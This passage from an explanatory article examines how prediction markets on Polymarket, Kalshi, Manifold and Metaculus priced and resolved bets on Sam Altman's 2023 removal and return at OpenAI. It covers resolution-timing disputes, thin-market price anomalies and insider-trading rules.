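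The Byron market is a closer match, because traders there disagreed about whether a chief executive was someone with the title or someone doing the job. A camera at a Coldplay concert had caught Byron embracing Astronomer's head of human resources. According to Polymarket Guide's *Was Andy Byron Out?*, Yes won if he stopped being chief executive at any point from 17 to 25 July 2025, and an announcement of his resignation or firing was enough. On 18 July, Astronomer confirmed that he was on leave and that Pete DeJoy was interim chief executive. The price of Yes rose from around 60 cents to 90, and someone proposed to UMA that the market resolve to Yes.

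Supporters of Yes argued that Byron had lost his duties to DeJoy. Opponents replied that he still had the title, and one trader suggested that a company could have two chief executives at once. Polymarket Guide's *The Fundamental Disagreement* also records that a trader objected to the comparison with OpenAI because OpenAI had formally removed Altman before appointing an interim replacement, whereas Astronomer had not confirmed that Byron was out. Polymarket sided with the opponents within three hours, and Yes fell from 90 cents to 55.

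Byron resigned the next day, which removed any doubt about the outcome, but the market did not pay out immediately. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* explains that traders had already proposed and disputed an outcome twice on 18 July, and that UMA judges a proposal on the information available when someone submits it. The voters unanimously found the proposal too early. Nobody could submit a new one until the old disputes had cleared, so the market did not resolve to Yes until 22 July. The winning shares stayed at 99.9 cents in the meantime.

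The same thing could have happened to the return market. Suppose someone had proposed Yes on 22 November and others had disputed it until it went to a vote. If UMA had applied the same policy, token holders would have had to judge whether Altman had resumed his role as of 22 November, even if OpenAI reinstated him before voting ended. A finding of "too early" would have restarted the process, so proposing Yes too soon could easily have delayed the payout.

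But voters don't always reject a premature proposal. Liu and colleagues describe a March 2025 market, with about $7 million in volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed Yes although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement, others challenged it, and the market still resolved to Yes. A challenge to an early Yes on Altman might have failed too, particularly when newspapers were already reporting that he had been reinstated.

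In Altman's case, the announcement came before the event. The order was reversed in a 2026 Polymarket market on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's bitcoin-holding company, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket then added a note to the market that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify". The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to No.

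Traders who had bet on Yes were furious, with some reason. They had bet that Strategy would sell, and it did, but Polymarket published the decisive condition only after the deadline. One of them, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the note left UMA's voters no choice. Their opponents could reply that a market has to stop accepting evidence at some point, but that argument is much stronger when the rules state the cut-off from the beginning.

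The Strategy standard would probably have helped the No side in the Shear market. Voters would have had to ignore OpenAI's statement of 29 November, because it came after the deadline, and rely on what was public by the 26th. By then reporters had been writing for days that Shear was out.

### Polymarket's later bets on Altman

Polymarket has since addressed the timing problem in its markets on whether Altman will leave OpenAI. In one that ran from 25 September to 31 December 2024, an announcement of his resignation or firing would immediately resolve the market to Yes, "regardless of when the announced resignation/firing goes into effect", under the rules listed on Struct. The same clause appears in two other markets listed there, *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before April?* (2024) and *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO before 2027?*.

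The clause has already affected a market on another chief executive, Apple's Tim Cook. Accrue's *Which CEOs will be out before 2027?* lists that market, which has the same rules, as resolved at 100%. According to a copy of Polymarket's page of the same name, it resolved to Yes because Cook announced on 20 April 2026 that he would step down on 1 September. Under rules like the return market's, traders could have argued that the market could not resolve until September.

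These later markets also cover a departure "for any length of time", so a repeat of November 2023 would count as Altman leaving even if he were back within a week. But the Byron rules included both that phrase and an announcement clause, and traders still disagreed about what it meant to stop being chief executive. Even if the return market had included an announcement clause, someone could have objected that an agreement in principle, with the details unsettled, was only an announcement that Altman would probably return.

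## Other bets on the crisis, on Polymarket and elsewhere

Polymarket had eight markets on the OpenAI crisis by Sunday 19 November, according to CoinDesk. Traders could bet on who would run the company, on its board, on Altman's next venture and on whether he would end up in court. Most of these markets were far smaller than the one on Altman's return, and few of their prices survive. The outcomes in the table are based on what happened and, where recorded, on the final trades.

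| Yes pays if | Deadline | Volume | Accounts | Known price of Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four directors leave | 26 Nov 2023 | $45,000 | 45 | None | No |
| OpenAI or Altman announces his return to the board | 30 Nov 2023 | $15,000 | 47 | 0.1 cents at the end | No |
| Altman announces a new company | 24 Nov 2023 | $90,000 | 93 | 24 cents on 20 Nov, 0.3 at the end | No |
| Sutskever keeps a full-time job at OpenAI | 1 Jan 2024 | $44,000 | 78 | 99.9 cents at the end | Yes |
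| Altman sues OpenAI | 31 Dec 2023 | Unclear | 34 | 0.1 cents at the end | No |
| Prosecutors charge Altman with a crime | 30 Nov 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 cent on 20 Nov | No |

### The board

According to the rules on Struct, the first of these markets resolved to Yes only if Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley all left the board by 26 November. OpenAI's staff had demanded in their letter that all four leave. A trader who expected the staff to succeed might have bought Yes in both this market and the return market. That trader would have won the return bet but lost this one, because the deal that brought Altman back kept D'Angelo on the board.

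A bet that all four directors would leave is also hard to interpret, because the chance of that can't be higher than the chance that the most secure one leaves. If traders gave D'Angelo a 30% chance of leaving and the other three 90% each, a Yes share would be worth 30 cents at most. Someone who saw only that price might think the board was fairly safe, even though traders expected most of the directors to leave.

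Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States, avoided this problem by offering a separate bet on each director. Kalshi's *OpenAI board members leaving before 2024?* (2023) lists Toner, McCauley and Sutskever as Yes and D'Angelo as No. A departure counted once it was announced, even if it took effect later. Polymarket's rules required the directors to step down "officially", which could have raised the same problem as in the Shear market if D'Angelo had also left.

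An announcement by 30 November would have been enough for Polymarket's market on Altman's own board seat to resolve to Yes, but none came. In the last trades on Struct, Yes shares usually cost 0.1 cents. An account called moneybeast spent about $3.51 on 3,511 Yes shares at that price, which would have paid $3,511 if OpenAI had made the announcement in time.

In the middle of those purchases, somebody else paid 23 cents each for 75 Yes shares. The trades just before and after were at 0.1 cents, so Altman's chances are very unlikely to have jumped to 23% and dropped back. The buyer probably accepted whatever was on offer in a nearly empty order book. Someone in the lawsuit market similarly spent $5 on Yes at 33.4 cents when the previous trade was at 0.7 cents. Anyone who checked the latest price right after that trade would have thought a lawsuit was a serious possibility.

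### A new company or a job at Microsoft?

Early on 20 November, minutes before Nadella announced Altman's new research team at Microsoft, a Yes share cost 24 cents in the new-company market and 10 cents in the return market. Traders therefore thought Altman was more than twice as likely to announce a company within five days as to get his old job back within six weeks.

A Yes holder could have argued that this was effectively a new venture, because Altman would be running it and the staff letter had raised the prospect of most of OpenAI following him there. The rules accepted media reports and official company announcements as evidence, so it might not have mattered that Nadella was the one who announced it.

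But a research team inside Microsoft isn't a new company on any ordinary reading, and the rules on Struct required the announcement to "explicitly reference the creation of a new company and not merely imply it". The company did not have to exist by 24 November, but someone had to say that Altman was creating it, and Nadella's post did not meet that condition.

Kalshi's *Sam Altman starts new company before 2024?* (2023) explicitly excluded the Microsoft role. It also excluded advisory roles, taking over an existing AI company and vague tweets such as "new thing coming soon", but a new venture in AI chips would have counted. Kalshi had the advantage of writing these rules after the Microsoft announcement, when Polymarket's market was already open. Kalshi settled the bet as "Doesn't start".

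The two prices are not directly comparable. Kalshi's traders had until the end of the year, which should have made Yes more likely, but Kalshi's price chart goes up only to 10%. They could also bet only on an AI organisation, and they already knew that Altman had another job offer. No Polymarket price survives from the hours after Nadella's post, so it is unclear how much that news alone moved the market. In the last trades, Yes cost less than 1 cent. One account paid about $3,950 for 3,966 No shares, for a profit of roughly $12.

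### Sutskever's job and the lawsuit

Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return, so it was reasonable to doubt that he would last at OpenAI. Polymarket's rules required him to remain in "a full-time position" through 1 January 2024, so the market could still resolve to Yes if he lost his board seat or even his title as chief scientist.

Yes shares sold for between 89 and 99.9 cents in the last trades on Struct. At 89 cents, an account called 50Whence sold 400 Yes shares for $356 while another account sold 400 No shares for $44. Neither trader needed a buyer, because the exchange could cancel the 400 pairs of shares and split the $400 behind them between the two sellers. 50Whence would have received another $44 by waiting for the result.

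The same account and one called MAGA4eva appear in the closing trades of the new-company, board-seat and lawsuit markets. The account totals in the table therefore count some people several times. The prices in these markets were also not independent, since one trader's mistaken view of the crisis could have affected several of them.

Struct lists the lawsuit market's volume as $2 million, from 209 transactions by 34 accounts. That would make it more than five times as big as the return market, with an average transaction of nearly $9,600. But the last 25 trades total only about $3,200, and the largest was $2,120. Even if all 209 transactions had been that large, the volume would have been about $443,000.

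It is unclear how Struct arrived at $2 million. A few very large early trades could explain the difference, but CoinDesk described the return market as the most liquid on 20 November and mentioned no such sums. An error seems more likely than a huge bet that nobody noticed, so the figure is not a reliable measure of interest in a lawsuit. Altman did not sue, and Yes ended at 0.1 cents.

### Forecasts on other sites

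The earliest surviving forecasts come from Manifold, where people bet with play money. beza1e1's *Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*, a newsletter from the day after the dismissal, summarised several Manifold markets. Mira Murati was the favourite to become permanent chief executive, the answer on whether Altman would return within a year was "Probably not", and traders thought he would most likely found another company. No Polymarket prices exist for that Saturday, so these markets are the closest available evidence of what forecasters thought before the weekend's negotiations became public.

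Manifold also had a market, *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, on whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024. Its comments include an undated purchase that moved the price from 11% to 12%. That is close to Polymarket's 10 cents after the Shear news, but it is only one trade. A later copy of the page shows 93%. One user asked why it wasn't above 95%, and another answered that the end of 2024 was a long time away.

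The full price path is missing, but the blogger Scott Alexander described the shape of one Manifold chart in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023). The price collapsed when the board fired Altman, rose with the first plan to bring him back, fell when that plan failed and rose again with the second. This suggests that forecasters took the first round of talks seriously. Alexander also noticed that the chart embedded in his post wrongly showed a gradual decline from October, so a copied chart can misrepresent how the price moved.

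Kalshi opened its market on OpenAI's next permanent chief executive at 4:45 p.m. Eastern on 20 November. Traders could choose Altman, Murati, Emmett Shear or Kyle Vogt. Interim appointments did not count. Kalshi closed trading at 10:13 a.m. on 22 November, about nine hours after OpenAI announced the agreement in principle.

Kalshi lists the payout at 11 a.m. on 31 December 2024, more than 13 months later. If that is right, the winners could not sell their shares or collect their money for over a year. But these may be scheduled dates that Kalshi never updated, since it lists the payout on Toner's departure at 11 a.m. on 31 December 2023, the end of the period for that bet. The winners may have received their money much sooner.

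On Metaculus, where forecasters submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, 179 people answered the question *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* The final community forecast was 99%, and the question resolved Yes. Without the dates of the individual forecasts, the 99% is not evidence of foresight, because most people could have entered theirs after reading the news.

| Site | What had to happen | Deadline | Stakes | Surviving forecasts |
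|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Altman resumes his role | 31 Dec 2023 | Cryptocurrency | 10, 55 and about 97 cents |
| Kalshi | Altman is OpenAI's choice as next permanent chief executive | 31 Dec 2024 | Dollars | None |
| Metaculus | Altman returns as chief executive | Before 2026 | Points | 99%, undated |
| Manifold | Altman is chief executive at the end of 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | Play money | 11–12%, later 93%, both undated |

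Every return that counted on Polymarket would also have counted on Metaculus, whose deadline was two years later. A consistent forecaster should therefore have given Metaculus' question at least as high a probability at any moment. Manifold's question has no such relationship to Polymarket's, because Altman could have returned in December and left again in June, or stayed away until the spring and then come back. A forecast of 93% on Manifold is therefore compatible with a price of 97 cents on Polymarket.

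Kalshi's market is the most similar to Polymarket's return market, since both involved real money and both were settled by Altman's return. But if OpenAI had made Shear permanent and then changed its mind in December, a bet on Altman's return would have won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi. The lack of dated prices is a bigger problem than any of these differences, because the other sites' surviving records are not enough to establish whether Polymarket's traders were ahead of other forecasters or behind them.

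### Betting on the reason for the firing

Many forecasters wanted to know why the board had fired Altman, but Alexander argued that it is hard to design a market for a "why" question. On a Manifold market with 1.7 million units of play money, users could add their own answers, and some added duplicates or answers that barely differed, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative".

This makes the prices hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of the betting favours the view that Altman misled the board, split equally between those two answers. Each would stand at 30%, which would make disagreement look much greater than it was. The market's creator promised to count every true answer as correct, but that rewarded vague answers. The creator disqualified one submission that repeated the board's own statement that Altman had not been consistently candid.

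As a remedy, Alexander suggested a short list of mutually exclusive answers plus "Other". But the creator has to write that list before knowing the facts, and if the real explanation is something new, all the serious possibilities end up under "Other". Alexander preferred a second market in which the answers were exclusive and the creator could apparently divide the credit, for example 90% to a boardroom dispute and 10% to a technical breakthrough. This still depends on the creator's judgment of how much each cause mattered.

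By early December, most of the leading answers in the first market gave the same explanation, that the directors thought Altman had manipulated them in an attempt to remove Toner. This was the bettors' belief, and OpenAI had not confirmed it.

Polymarket's bet on criminal charges was much easier to settle but revealed less. Yes was priced at 1 cent on 20 November, after Axios reported a leaked memo that ruled out malfeasance as the reason for the firing. A No outcome meant only that prosecutors had not charged Altman by the end of the month, which left nearly every other explanation for the firing open.

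### Inside information

According to its market pages, Kalshi bars anyone who has undisclosed information that could affect the price, as well as employees of the organisations it relies on to verify the outcome. OpenAI's staff therefore could not bet on the next chief executive, and staff of OpenAI and Bloomberg could not bet on the directors. The surviving copies of these pages date from after the markets closed, so the wording may have been different in November 2023.

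It is unclear whether Polymarket's terms restricted trading on inside information at that time. Jacobs, McKay and Salley (2026), in *Any Bets on Who Will Regulate Prediction Markets?*, examined the January 2026 terms and found bans on fraud, manipulation and breaking the law, but no explicit ban on insider trading. Polymarket probably had no explicit ban in 2023 either, since it would have had to remove it by 2026. In 2025, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, was still praising the incentive to "divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo.

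An OpenAI employee who traded on the talks might still have broken US law. A regulation that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted in 2011 covers trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty, such as a promise of confidentiality to an employer. But Jacobs and colleagues wrote that the regulator had not yet brought an insider-trading case over a prediction market, so nobody had tested how the rule applied to such markets.

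On 23 March 2026, Polymarket announced explicit rules on insider trading. Traders may not use confidential information if that would violate a duty to someone else, or use a tip from a person who was not free to trade on it. They also may not bet on an outcome they can influence. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that the rules cover both the offshore exchange and the newer American one.

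These rules would have barred OpenAI's directors from betting on Altman's return, along with any friend who had heard about the talks from a director and should have known the information was confidential. It is less clear whether they would have barred the staff who signed the letter, who had enormous influence over the outcome as a group but probably not as individuals, since more than 700 signed.

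Polymarket now investigates suspicious trades. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reported that the company had examined dozens of bets on the US midterm elections and, according to an unnamed source, had referred at least two cases to the regulator.

The only documented suspicion of insider trading in the 2023 markets concerns one bet on Altman's return. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company considered the age of each account, its trading history and the importance of the bet. In one case, someone used a new wallet to bet on Altman's return two days after his dismissal, made more than $16,000 and never bet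 from that wallet again.

That pattern fits an insider, but it also fits a newcomer who followed the news, won and left. The price the buyer paid would help distinguish them, but the report doesn't give it. At 60 cents, a $16,000 profit would have required a $24,000 stake, and the buyer could have been acting on Sunday's public reports of negotiations. At 10 cents, a stake of less than $1,800 would have been enough, but the buyer would have been betting against the news that Shear had the job. That would be more suspicious, though some people buy long shots without inside information.

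OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, Wired reported in the same story. The company has not identified the employee or the trades, and the story does not connect either to the November 2023 bets.
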